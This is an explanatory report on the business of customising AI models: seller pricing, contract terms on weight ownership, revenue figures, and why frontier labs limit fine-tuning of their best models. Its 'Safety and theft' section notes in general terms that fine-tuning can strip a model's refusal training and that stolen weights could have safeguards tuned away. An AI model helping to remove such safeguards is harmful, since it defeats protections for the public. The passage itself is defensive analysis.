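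The 13-fold figure is also an average across tests of mathematics, science and games, and prices for office work may fall at a different rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. At the threefold end, the limit on savings would be about ten months. Prices fall much more slowly for companies that always want the newest model. For example, Anthropic charged only 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

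Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents rose for much of 2026. Renting a B200 cost $8.92, up from $6.38 three months earlier. Phillips attributes cheaper tokens to open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that AI companies are charging less than their costs. If so, customers who pay per token get a subsidy that a company running its own model doesn't, but sellers could withdraw it.

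High rents raise costs for a company that rents chips, but one that already owns them can earn more by renting out what it doesn't use. Rents may not stay high. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI start-ups had rented too much. On 4 December, CFi.CN reported that rents had mostly held up after a small drop.

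CFi.CN reports that, at current rents, cloud providers recover what they paid for their chips in about nine months. A company confident of steady work for longer than that might do better to buy chips or sign a long lease. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Adding It Up* that customers with AI data-centre contracts of five years or more pay a quarter to just under half of the short-term price. Those contracts are for huge amounts of computing, and a smaller customer may not get such a large discount. It would also have to keep paying for the chips even if token prices fell enough to make paying per token cheaper.

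## Who sells customised models, and how are they paid?

Sellers of customised models charge in four main ways: a platform licence combined with the work of embedded engineers, a yearly subscription, a price per token of training, or a licence to run a model privately. Most rely on continuing income from renewals, hosting or repeated training after the first project. Customers can usually take a tuned open-weight model elsewhere, but often can't do so with a commercially licensed model, even when they hold a copy of the weights. Mistral is the largest specialist with public revenue figures, but those figures include much besides customisation.

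### Mistral Forge

Mistral launched Forge in March 2026. Before that, it offered a simpler fine-tuning service in which customers supplied example answers. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told VentureBeat that the earlier service was enough for a proof of concept, but customers needed more advanced methods to get the performance they wanted.

Forge gives customers the methods Mistral uses on its own models, including recipes for mixing data, tools for generating artificial examples and software for spreading training across many chips. It covers every stage from continued pre-training to reinforcement learning. Mistral AI's *Build AI models that know your enterprise* also lists tests tied to the customer's goals, a record of every model version, and monitoring for changes in the model's behaviour. At launch Forge worked only with Mistral's models, though Salamanca said it would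 later support other open-weight models.

Training can run on Mistral's clusters, on dedicated machines rented from Mistral, or in the customer's own data centre. A customer that uses its own chips pays Mistral a licence fee for the platform but nothing for computing. It can pay extra for help preparing data and for Mistral scientists to work alongside its staff. Salamanca said that Mistral sees none of the data when training runs on the customer's machines, although a Mistral scientist working on the project would presumably see some of it.

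The projects Salamanca described all involve material that general models have never seen. Mistral customised its coding model for Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, to translate old code written in an internal language. Migrating the code by hand took a year, and engineers needed six months of training before they could help. Mistral also trained a model to fill gaps in damaged ancient manuscripts for a public institution, and worked with hedge funds that have private languages for quantitative trading. For one fund, it helped design the tests and then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's scores on them. Other named customers include the chip-equipment maker ASML, the European Space Agency, the IT services company Reply and two Singapore government bodies, one of them HTX.

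People do much of the work of customising models. In a listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace, Mistral AI offers an "Embedded AI Lab", a dedicated team that helps a customer choose a project, builds the system, connects it to the customer's software, monitors it and teaches the customer's staff to take over. Mistral quotes prices privately. Mistral AI's *Your domain expertise. Your custom models. In your control* reports more than 100 custom models in production and more than ten labs set up with customers. It doesn't define "custom model", so some of the models may be lightly tuned.

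Salamanca told VentureBeat that no competitor sold embedded scientists as part of a training platform, but OpenAI had announced a similar service in 2023, in which its researchers would build custom models with customers. Software may eventually do more of the scientists' work. Mistral is testing agents that launch training experiments, and Forge also lets agents search for good settings and generate data.

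### What a Mistral customer keeps

Under Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which cover customers who buy through a cloud provider or reseller, Mistral remains the sole owner of its models and gives the customer a right to use them. The customer owns its data and the "developments" it makes to customise a model. But when the contract ends, the customer must stop using the customised model, destroy every copy on its own machines within seven days and certify that it has done so. These terms are much less generous than Mistral's *#1 in Sovereign AI* advertising, which promises "frontier open-weight models you own and control".

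The contract ends automatically if Mistral's agreement with the cloud provider or reseller ends, and Mistral can withdraw a product with six months' notice. Holding the weights protects these customers from a sudden loss of service, but they can't rely on keeping the model permanently.

A customer that leaves can still reuse its cleaned data, tests and practice environments, which cost Thomson Reuters far more than its final training run. The customer might also have a claim to a LoRA adapter it trained itself, because under the contract it owns its developments. The adapter would be little use without the Mistral model it was made for.

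Customers who hold the weights must also protect them as carefully as their own secrets and report any leak immediately. Mistral watermarks each copy so that it can trace the source of a leak. It also promises to cover some intellectual-property claims over its products, but not claims that arise from changes made by anyone else, which is a significant gap for a company that does its own fine-tuning.

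Customers who host models themselves also keep paying the lab. In separate terms for products on customers' own infrastructure, Mistral AI (2026) requires quarterly reports from customers whose contracts limit the number of users, pages or machines. It can audit them once a year and charge for any extra use. Customers must configure and troubleshoot their own machines. Mistral therefore earns a recurring fee without paying for chips or electricity.

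A company can avoid these restrictions by downloading an Apache 2.0 model, such as Mistral Small 4, and training it without Forge. The Apache licence doesn't expire, and it permits changes and commercial use without a separate licence from Mistral. Mistral AI's advice to customers is confusing because it describes its Apache models as licensed for research and individual use and says that commercial deployments need a Mistral licence. Large companies that buy from Mistral directly may also be able to negotiate better terms than those in the partner contract.

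### Amazon Nova Forge

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells yearly subscriptions to Nova Forge, the service Reddit used. AWS launched it on 2 December 2025 and told CNBC it would cost $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025). That is about a quarter of the cost of one AI engineer at $400,000 a year, so the subscription can't pay for much individual help from engineers. AWS now shows the subscription price only in its customer console.

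Subscribers to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) get versions of Amazon's Nova models saved at several points in training. A company with a lot of raw text can start from an early version, which absorbs new knowledge more easily. One with a moderate amount can start from a version saved midway through training, and one with only labelled examples can tune the finished model. Customers can also run reinforcement learning with scores from their own systems, such as a physics simulator or a private set of coding tests.

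Nova Forge's most unusual feature is that customers can mix their own documents with the training data Amazon selected for Nova at each stage of training. Amazon calls this "open training" and calls the resulting models "Novellas". Companies that continue to train an open-weight model usually don't have its original data, which makes it harder to preserve the model's existing skills. Thomson Reuters, for example, had to find substitutes for Qwen's data and then merge the old and new weights.

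The subscription doesn't cover all the computing. Customers also pay to rent Amazon's chips for training, and pay again to use the finished model. For on-demand use, AWS charges the same per token for a customised Nova model as for the standard one. This is valuable to companies with irregular demand, because Amazon bears the cost of idle chips.

Customers may not own their customised models as fully as Amazon's marketing suggests. AWS says in *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* that "Every model you build stays yours", and the model does stay in the customer's own AWS account. But Info-Tech Research Group found no method in Amazon's documentation for exporting a customised Nova model's weights. A customer that leaves AWS can take its training data but would have to train another model.

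Amazon has since offered Nova Forge alongside tools for tuning its Ergo model and open-weight models such as Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen. Customers who tune an open-weight model can leave Amazon more easily, because they can get the starting model elsewhere. Amazon can afford to offer this choice because it rents out the chips whichever model a customer picks.

Customers' statements on the AWS site suggest that much of the demand is for specialised technical work. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries needed a model that could work with its private code. It reports that its customised version of Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's smaller models, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percentage points at writing new code. Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug developer, is using the service to predict the properties of molecules and reports beating Claude Sonnet 4 by 20% to 50%. Amazon selected these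 examples, and Anthropic has released much stronger models since. The examples still help explain why a company might pay for a model that scores well below the best models on general tests.

### Tinker and Together AI

Thinking Machines Lab charges for training by the token. A Tinker customer's training program runs on an ordinary computer and controls the lab's chips mainly through four functions:

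- `forward_backward` runs the model on a batch of examples and calculates how each trainable weight should change to reduce the error.
- `optim_step` makes those changes.
- `sample` generates text, either to test the model or to produce attempts for reinforcement learning.
- `save_state` stores the model's progress so that training can resume later.

The customer calls the first two functions thousands of times and can change the data or the scoring method at any time. This gives the customer far more control than a service that accepts a file and returns a finished model. The customer also needs staff who know how to design a training run, because Thinking Machines doesn't supply a team to do it.

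In late 2025, training on Tinker cost $0.40 per million tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and $2.04 for the 235-billion-parameter version. Three passes over 10 million tokens would have cost $12 with the small model and $61 with the large one. The same job would have cost $240 at OpenAI's 2023 price for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Reinforcement learning costs more because customers also pay for the text the model generates as it attempts each task.

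These prices include the computing, so Thinking Machines bears the cost when its chips are idle. It reduces this risk by using LoRA, which lets many customers share one copy of a model. Even so, training alone would need enormous volume to become a large business. At $2.04 per million tokens, Thinking Machines would have to process 49 trillion training tokens to earn $100 million, about nine times as many as the Allen Institute used to pretrain Olmo 3.

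Tinker's customers can download their adapters and run them elsewhere with the matching open-weight model, so its repeat business depends on customers returning to train again because they have new data or a better starting model has appeared. Some companies do retrain repeatedly. C3 AI, for example, has had five generations of Narwhal, though it did not need a seller's permission to keep each version.

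Thinking Machines released its own models, Inkling, in 2026. Until then, it had sold training on other developers' models and relied on companies such as Alibaba and Meta to keep publishing their weights. With Inkling, it can supply the starting model as well as the training, as Amazon does with Nova. It also has to recover the cost of developing models, which a company that only rents out training doesn't have. Customers' freedom to leave now depends partly on the licence for the model they choose.

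Together AI, an American cloud company that specialises in open-weight models, also charges by the token but automates more of the work. A customer uploads its examples, chooses a model and a few settings, and gets back a tuned version whose weights it can download. In 2025, Together charged $0.48 per million tokens for LoRA training on models with up to 16 billion weights, and $0.54 for full fine-tuning.

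Hosting gives Together a better chance of recurring income than training does. A customer that stays after training pays either for the tokens it uses or for chips reserved for its model. Fireworks has a similar arrangement with Cursor. These providers have to compete for hosting on price and reliability, because the customer can take its model to a competitor.

### Cohere and private licences

Cohere, a Canadian lab that sells mainly to businesses and governments, licenses its models to run on a customer's premises or in its private cloud area. The customer pays for the chips, and Cohere earns licence and support fees. According to Asplund's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, Cohere uses customers' existing cloud infrastructure, whereas Mistral is building data centres. Cohere therefore needs less capital but forgoes income from renting out computing power.

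Reuters reported in May 2025 that private deployment made up about 85% of Cohere's business, with profit margins of around 80%. Such high margins are plausible if customers pay for the computing and Cohere delivers the same software to many of them. However, the 85% measures where the models run, so it would include a bank that licenses a standard Cohere model for its own data centre and customises nothing.

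Cohere has published the weights of several models for non-commercial use only. A company can download and test one, but needs a contract to use it in its business. Under Mistral's partner terms, too, having the files does not by itself give the right to keep using them.

Large labs sell private licences too. Google offers an appliance that runs its closed Gemini models on a customer's premises, and Sacra identifies it as a direct competitor to Mistral in Europe. Cohere has also moved into finished products with North, a platform for agents that do office work, which it launched in January 2025. North gives customers a reason to renew even if they never train a model.

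### Consulting or software

The terms below are typical of each seller, though large customers may negotiate their own.

| Seller | Main charge | Who provides the training chips | Income after the first project | Can the customer leave with the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Forge | Platform licence, with optional fees for data work and scientists | The customer or Mistral | Licence renewals, support and further projects | No, under the partner terms |
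| Amazon Nova Forge | Yearly subscription | Amazon, which charges for their use | Subscription, computing and use of the model | Amazon documents no way to export Nova weights |
| Tinker and Together AI | Price per token of training | The seller, which includes them in the price | Retraining and, for Together, hosting | Yes, subject to the original model's licence |
| Cohere | Licence for private use | The customer, when it trains on its own systems | Licence renewals and support | Only while it has a licence |

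Consulting firms sell their employees' time, so they need more employees to earn more, whereas software companies can sell the same program again at little extra cost. Mistral sells both staff time and software. Forbes' *How France’s Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire By Not Being American* (2026) and Nolan's *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (2026) both compare it with Palantir, an American company that sends engineers to work inside customers' organisations and sells them software that they keep paying for after the engineers leave.

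Suppose a customer pays $1 million a year for a licence and $2 million for embedded scientists who cost the seller $1.6 million. In the first year, the scientists bring in two-thirds of the revenue but only $400,000 of profit, before other costs. If they leave after a year and the customer renews its licence, revenue falls from $3 million to $1 million, while profit falls only from $1.4 million to $1 million. The scientists are therefore worth having mainly if they make the customer more likely to keep the licence.

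Customised models go out of date, which gives their sellers a better chance of repeat business than most consulting projects do. The seller can offer to repeat the training with the existing data and tests, which should take less work than the first project. By then, though, the customer may have learned to do the training itself.

The customer's rights are closer to those in a software contract than in a consulting contract. Consulting clients normally keep the reports or systems they have paid for, but a Mistral customer under the partner terms may spend months supplying data and experts' time and still have to delete the resulting model when the contract ends. That is harsher than losing an ordinary software subscription, because the customer helped to make the product. A company negotiating such a deal has good reason to ask for a permanent licence to the finished model, even without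 updates.

Mistral's recent growth depends on large contracts of this mixed kind. Marjorie Janiewicz, its chief revenue officer, told Nolan that most customers have "very large strategic" deals lasting several years. The recruitment tracker Zeki Data found that a third of Mistral's 168 open jobs involved selling to or working with businesses, and took this as a sign that Mistral was embedding more technical staff with customers. Forbes put Mistral's staff at about 700.

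### What the sellers earn

Mistral made $200 million in revenue in 2025, according to Forbes. By early 2026, its annualised revenue was more than $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* explains that Mistral calculated this by multiplying the previous month's sales by 12. The $200 million and $400 million figures are consistent, because if annualised revenue rose steadily from $20 million to $400 million over a year, actual sales for that year would be about $210 million.

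Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, forecast in April that monthly revenue would reach about $80 million by December 2026, or $960 million annualised. Nolan reports that Mistral was on track for more than $1 billion in revenue by the end of the year, which is probably also an annualised figure. If monthly revenue rose steadily from $33 million in January to $80 million in December, total revenue for 2026 would be about $680 million. Even $80 million a month would be about a seventieth of Anthropic's monthly average in the third quarter.

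Only part of Mistral's revenue comes from customisation. *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the company's main business as selling managed versions of its models in the cloud, along with tools for building custom ones. Mistral also sells Vibe, an agent for coding and office work, and Studio, a service for building and running agents. Customers can use both with a standard model. Mistral also plans to rent out more computing, which will make its total revenue an even weaker guide to demand for fine-tuning.

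Embedded engineers don't always customise models. Forbes reports that "a chunk" of Mistral's revenue comes from Palantir-style consulting deals. These include a project at the bank HSBC, where a Mistral team in the London offices is building tools that let the bank's 200,000 employees automate tasks such as compliance checks. HSBC uses several companies' models and chose Mistral for work with sensitive data because it needs to control where the data and the model are kept. Much of that work may use standard models. TIME (2026) reports that France's armed forces ministry agreed in January to deploy Mistral on national infrastructure, but that agreement is about hosting and doesn't by itself show that the models are customised.

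Mistral had more than 100 major business customers when its annualised revenue reached $400 million, so they paid an average of at most about $4 million a year each, even if they accounted for all of its sales. By September, Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* put the number of these customers at more than 125. ASML, one of the best-known, is also a major investor in Mistral, so its contract may be weaker evidence of demand than one from a company with no stake.

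Mistral is growing but not yet profitable, which Forbes attributes to the high costs of computing and data. A seller can avoid paying for computing when customers use their own chips, but Mistral still has to train the general models its custom ones depend on. It raised €3 billion in September, partly to buy more computing for training. A fine-tuning service that uses other companies' open-weight models doesn't have to pay to train general models, but it has less to offer a customer that could use the same models elsewhere.

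Asplund of Sacra estimates that Cohere's annualised revenue across all its products was $240 million in 2025, up 287% in a year, which implies about $62 million the year before. Neither Cohere nor Mistral separates what it earns from customised models and what it earns from standard models run on private machines.

Amazon doesn't report Nova Forge's revenue, but the subscription fees are probably tiny by its standards. A thousand customers paying $100,000 a year each would bring in $100 million, less than 0.1% of AWS's annual sales. Amazon benefits more from the computing those customers rent to train their models and the tokens they buy afterwards. This makes it hard for a specialist to compete on the price of the training platform alone, because Amazon could give Nova Forge away and still make money from the customer.

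## Why do frontier labs offer so little fine-tuning of their best models?

None of the three main frontier labs offers public fine-tuning of its best model. OpenAI is closing its self-serve service, Anthropic's only tunable model appears to be a small one from 2024, and Google limits tuning to the faster, cheaper Gemini models. OpenAI says it is closing the service because fine-tuning is needed less. The work of serving and supporting customers' versions probably contributed, and the risk that tuning weakens a model's safety training may have too, but OpenAI didn't give either as a reason when it told developers about the closure.

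### OpenAI's withdrawal

In 2025, OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to large companies. Sawers recalls that its guide to enterprise AI compared a standard GPT model to an off-the-rack suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, but OpenAI is not adding models or features. It has announced more model retirements since May but has not changed the January date.

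Tuned models work until OpenAI retires the underlying model, and for many customers that date has already passed. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. It recommended replacing each with a newer standard model, such as GPT-5.4 nano for a tuned GPT-4.1 nano. Customers couldn't repeat their training on the replacement because OpenAI did not list the GPT-5 family as open to public fine-tuning. In October 2025, it had announced a private test of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, but most customers had no access to it.

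A developer with tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini asked in the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* whether training them had been a waste of money. The developer also complained that OpenAI already offered little choice, with supervised fine-tuning only for the GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini. If that is correct, public reinforcement fine-tuning at OpenAI ended when o4-mini was retired, about ten weeks before the official closing date. Another developer, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money and thought the change hurt the main appeal of its services. It is hard to know from these few comments how many customers felt the same way.

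The withdrawal covers only the self-serve service, and large customers may still be able to arrange custom training with OpenAI's staff. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI was charging at least $10 million for projects in which its engineers adapted models to a customer's data and built software around them. It's unclear how much of this work still involves changing a model's weights. OpenAI also says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but customers would have to ask whether this covers tuned models.

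### What Google and Anthropic still offer

Google has been expanding its fine-tuning service while OpenAI closes its own. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning became generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for a fourth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 20 November. Customers can also try a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning on Gemini 3.5 Flash. They can combine up to 16 ways of scoring the model's attempts, including their own Python code, and Google Cloud suggests that a few dozen to a few hundred prompts are often enough.

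| Lab | Strongest public models | Models customers can fine-tune | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | The larger GPT-4.1 models, for active customers until 6 January 2027 | OpenAI's own service |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude 3 Haiku, as of June 2026 | Amazon Bedrock |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google Cloud |

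Google had not announced tuning for any Gemini 4 model by late November, but it may still do so. Tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available five months after the model did, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash the gap was 11 weeks. The first Gemini 4 model came out on 13 October, so less time had passed than in either of those cases.

The lack of tuning for Google's larger models has lasted longer. In December 2025, Google Cloud still offered tuning for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it has since added tuning only for Flash and Flash-Lite models. In the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production expected to lose it on 17 June 2026 and could find no Gemini 3 model to tune in its place. Google Cloud later postponed the model's retirement to 16 October at the earliest, but customers who wanted to tune a newer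 Gemini still had to use a smaller one.

Anthropic sells fine-tuning only through Amazon. It announced a preview for Claude 3 Haiku, then its smallest model, in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*. The service became generally available on 1 November 2024, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed the model as tunable in June 2026, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have opened a newer one. Dilmegani's *LLM Fine-Tuning Guide for Enterprises* (2026) names Google and Anthropic as the main options for tuning a closed model. This overstates Anthropic's offering, since its tunable model dates from March 2024 and is several generations behind the current Haiku 5.5.

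### Low demand

OpenAI says its newer models follow instructions well enough for prompting to replace most fine-tuning. Menlo found that only 9% of models in production were fine-tuned in 2024, which supports the idea that demand was small. OpenAI's rule for inactive customers also suggests that it expected a fair number of organisations to have stopped using models they had trained, though it didn't publish usage figures.

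However, OpenAI helped cause the low demand by limiting what customers could tune. A business had to choose between a tuned version of an old model and a standard version of a new one. Many would sensibly choose the new model, but some might have tuned GPT-5.5 if OpenAI had let them.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the market was small because no training platform was flexible, reliable, fast and cheap enough, not because fine-tuning had little value. It has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells such a platform, but some of the most committed companies did want more than the frontier labs were selling. Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters started with commercial models and simple LoRA tuning, then moved to continued pre-training of an open-weight model. Neither OpenAI's self-serve service nor Google's Gemini tuning offers continued pre-training.

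Sawers also cites Jeremy Howard, an early developer of fine-tuning methods for language models, who argued in 2023 that most teams should replace fine-tuning, as they practised it, with continued pre-training. OpenAI has withdrawn fine-tuning without offering continued pre-training, so it has followed only half of Howard's suggestion, although Sawers writes that OpenAI is now following it. Low demand for fine-tuning could reasonably explain why OpenAI ended the service, but it is weaker evidence about how many companies would pay to customise a frontier model more deeply.

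### The cost of serving many versions

Full fine-tuning prevents customers from sharing chips as they do with a standard model, because each customer's requests need a different set of weights. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, each stored in one byte. The weights for a thousand customers' versions would take up 100 terabytes, the entire memory of 1,250 H100 chips. Most of those versions would be idle much of the time.

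LoRA avoids most of this cost because the customers' versions differ only in their adapters. For customer i, each adapted layer of the model calculates:

output = Wx + Bᵢ(Aᵢx)

Here x is the layer's input, W is the original matrix all the customers share, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ make up that customer's adapter. The chips can calculate Wx for a batch of requests from different customers, then add each customer's small correction. If an adapter has 0.8% as many weights as the model and stores each in two bytes, it takes 1.6 gigabytes. A thousand adapters take 1.6 terabytes, so the provider can keep them in ordinary computer memory and copy each one to the chips when that customer sends a request.

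Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford showed in 2023 that their system, S-LoRA, could serve thousands of adapters for a small model from a single chip. Google uses the same general approach. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains that the service trains LoRA adapters so that tuned models can run on its existing serving systems.

The extra charge for using a tuned model has fallen too. In 2023 OpenAI charged eight times the standard price for output from a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2025 it charged 1.5 times the standard price for a tuned GPT-4.1, and Google now charges the same premium for tuned Gemini 3 models. Amazon charges no premium for tuned Nova models. A seller may accept a loss to attract customers, but these prices suggest that a large provider can afford to serve many adapters.

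Fine-tuning, and reinforcement fine-tuning in particular, still uses chips that a lab could use for something else. One developer on OpenAI's forum guessed that the company had given up on fine-tuning until its new data centres gave it spare computing power. That is plausible for a lab short of chips, but OpenAI hasn't said so. Google and the S-LoRA paper have documented the technical overhead, but it is an inference that this overhead drove OpenAI's decision.

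### Supporting old models

A customer using a standard model can usually move to its successor by changing the model's name in the software, adjusting the prompts and testing the result. A customer with a tuned model has to repeat the training on the successor, which is possible only if the lab offers tuning for it. A lab that wants to retire a model with many tuned versions therefore has to either disrupt the customers who use them or keep the old model running.

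This happens often because frontier models have short lives. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini in April 2025 and scheduled their shutdown for 18 months later. It released GPT-5 in August 2025 and plans to remove it from its API on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. If fine-tuning for a model with GPT-5's lifespan became available five months after release, as with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a customer who started immediately would have about 11 months before it had to switch models, and might spend much of that time preparing data and testing.

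A provider also has to make each feature of its service support tuned models. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, but customers could not run tuned Gemini 3 models through its worldwide endpoint until November. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer who used a tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for batch work found that Google's documentation still ruled out batch processing for tuned models from Gemini 3 onwards. If the customer had been paying half the standard price for batch work, moving to a tuned Gemini 3 model at one and a half times the standard price would triple the price per token, even if both models had the same standard price.

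Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, said on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both sellers and users. OpenAI says it retires old models to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. The same reasons would apply to ending fine-tuning, though OpenAI didn't cite them for that.

In June 2026, a month after announcing the end of fine-tuning, OpenAI said that on 30 November it would close its platform for testing models, its visual tool for building agents and its store of reusable prompts. OpenAI may have decided to end fine-tuning as part of a wider effort to reduce the number of developer products it had to maintain.

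### Safety and theft

Fine-tuning can weaken the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Researchers from Princeton and other institutions reported this for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, and found some damage even when the training data was harmless. Similarly, when the Thomson Reuters team edited Qwen to be more politically neutral, the model did worse on a broad safety test. A lab that offers tuning therefore has to guard against customers who remove safeguards, whether deliberately or by accident.

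When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, it screened customers' training files for unsafe material using automated moderation that included GPT-4. Screening can catch openly harmful examples but may miss harmless-looking data that weakens safety training. To be more confident that a tuned model is safe, a lab would have to test it after training, which adds to the cost of every small job.

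The danger is greater with a more capable model. Google sells versions of Gemini 4 with fewer restrictions for defensive cybersecurity, but only to customers it has approved. If anyone could tune the ordinary version, some customers might remove the same restrictions without approval. This would be a good reason to limit tuning to smaller models, but Google hasn't given it as its reason, and the delay in offering tuning for Gemini 4 may have a simpler explanation.

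Safety also can't explain all the differences between labs. Google has accepted the risk of offering fine-tuning for fairly recent Flash models, and OpenAI has released open-weight models that anyone can tune without its supervision.

Letting customers host a frontier model themselves also creates a risk of theft. Someone who copied the weights could run the model without paying, tune away its safeguards and pass it on. The lab could sue under its contract with the customer, but it could not recover the model. Fine-tuning through a closed service adds little risk of theft because the customer never receives the weights.

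Labs have documented their concern about theft of model weights much more fully than any link between safety and the fine-tuning they offer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stronger security measures intended to protect the weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. This can make a big difference because frontier models are so large. A file the size of Kimi K3's weights, about 1.4 terabytes, would take 16 days to copy at one megabyte a second, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit would be little help if the lab had given copies of the weights to hundreds of customers with weaker security.

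### Control without the weights

Labs try to give customers the control they want without exposing the weights. Most often, they sell the model through the customer's existing cloud provider. Google lets customers hold the encryption keys for tuning jobs and tuned Gemini 3 models, and since November it has offered processing within Canada or Japan for the standard Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers can also use the cloud's network controls to keep their data from leaving an approved area. But the provider still runs the model and can retire it.

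Limits on data retention address a different worry. OpenAI offers a zero-retention option, and Anthropic's newer system stores logs in the customer's own cloud account. Neither requires the lab to make a separate model for the customer.

Google goes further with Google Distributed Cloud, its line of hardware and software for customers' own premises. In August 2025 it made Gemini generally available on the version for air-gapped sites, so a government agency can run the closed model in its own building. Google uses confidential computing, in which the chips keep data encrypted even while processing it, to prevent customers from copying the model and to keep their prompts private. The customer has physical control of the machines and data but can't modify the weights or move them to other hardware, as it could with an open-weight model.

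OpenAI has made at least one exception for a customer with very strong security. In January 2025 it agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Few businesses could protect a model as well, or would be important enough for an AI lab to make such an arrangement.

A lab is more likely to send most large customers engineers than model weights. OpenAI has a team of "forward-deployed" engineers who work with customers on site, and Anthropic said in September 2025 that it would expand its equivalent, the applied AI team, fivefold that year. These engineers connect a model to the customer's files and software, write instructions and tests, and build agents for particular jobs. The result can be specific to one company while still using the standard model. This suits the lab, which keeps selling tokens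 from that model, and the customer, which can switch to a better model without new training, though the prompts and tests may still need work.

A company that wants to keep a model for years, or teach it a private language, may not be satisfied with any of these arrangements. It will probably have to use an open-weight model, which OpenAI and other companies supply.

### Why OpenAI also releases open-weight models

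In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger has about 117 billion weights, of which about 5 billion are active for each token, and can run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI said it wanted to serve businesses and governments that needed to run and customise models on their own infrastructure, along with smaller organisations that couldn't afford its closed models. It also wanted developers to have open models made in the United States. At the time, Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek supplied many of the most widely used open models.

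OpenAI could accept the risk more easily because these were not its best models. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. They concluded that even this version did not reach the level OpenAI's safety policy classes as high capability. A frontier model might well reach that level after the same fine-tuning, and OpenAI could not recall it after release.

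The open models let OpenAI support customisation without running a service for it. Other companies do the training and hosting. In March 2026, for example, Amazon added gpt-oss-120b to a service for supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Users can also keep the weights for as long as they like. Google scheduled its hosted version of gpt-oss-20b to close on 21 October 2026, but companies can still run the model elsewhere.

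OpenAI may benefit if developers who start with its open models later buy its closed ones for harder work. But when a business tunes gpt-oss-120b on Amazon's service, Amazon can charge for the computing without owing OpenAI a licence fee, because the Apache licence doesn't require one.

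## How does customisation revenue differ from what a consumer chatbot earns?

A consumer chatbot earns small, fixed monthly payments from a minority of its users, and those payments have to cover the cost of serving everyone else. Businesses that use a standard model mostly pay by the token, so the lab earns more when they use it more. A lab that licenses a customised model to run on the customer's own machines doesn't pay to run it, but it earns nothing extra from heavier use unless the contract charges by usage. OpenAI and Anthropic now both earn most of their revenue from businesses, and neither appears to report how much comes from fine-tuning.

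The last column of the table applies when the customer hosts the model. If the lab hosts a customised model and charges by the token, the revenue is much like standard enterprise revenue.

| | Consumer chatbot | Standard model for businesses | Customised, self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Individuals and advertisers | Businesses, directly or through a cloud provider | One company or government agency per model |
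| What they pay for | A subscription, or space for adverts | Tokens or employees' seats | A licence, training work and support |
| Lab's cost of serving one more user | Computing, whether or not the user pays | Computing, which token fees normally cover | Almost none, because the customer supplies the chips |
| Free users | Most of them | Few | None |
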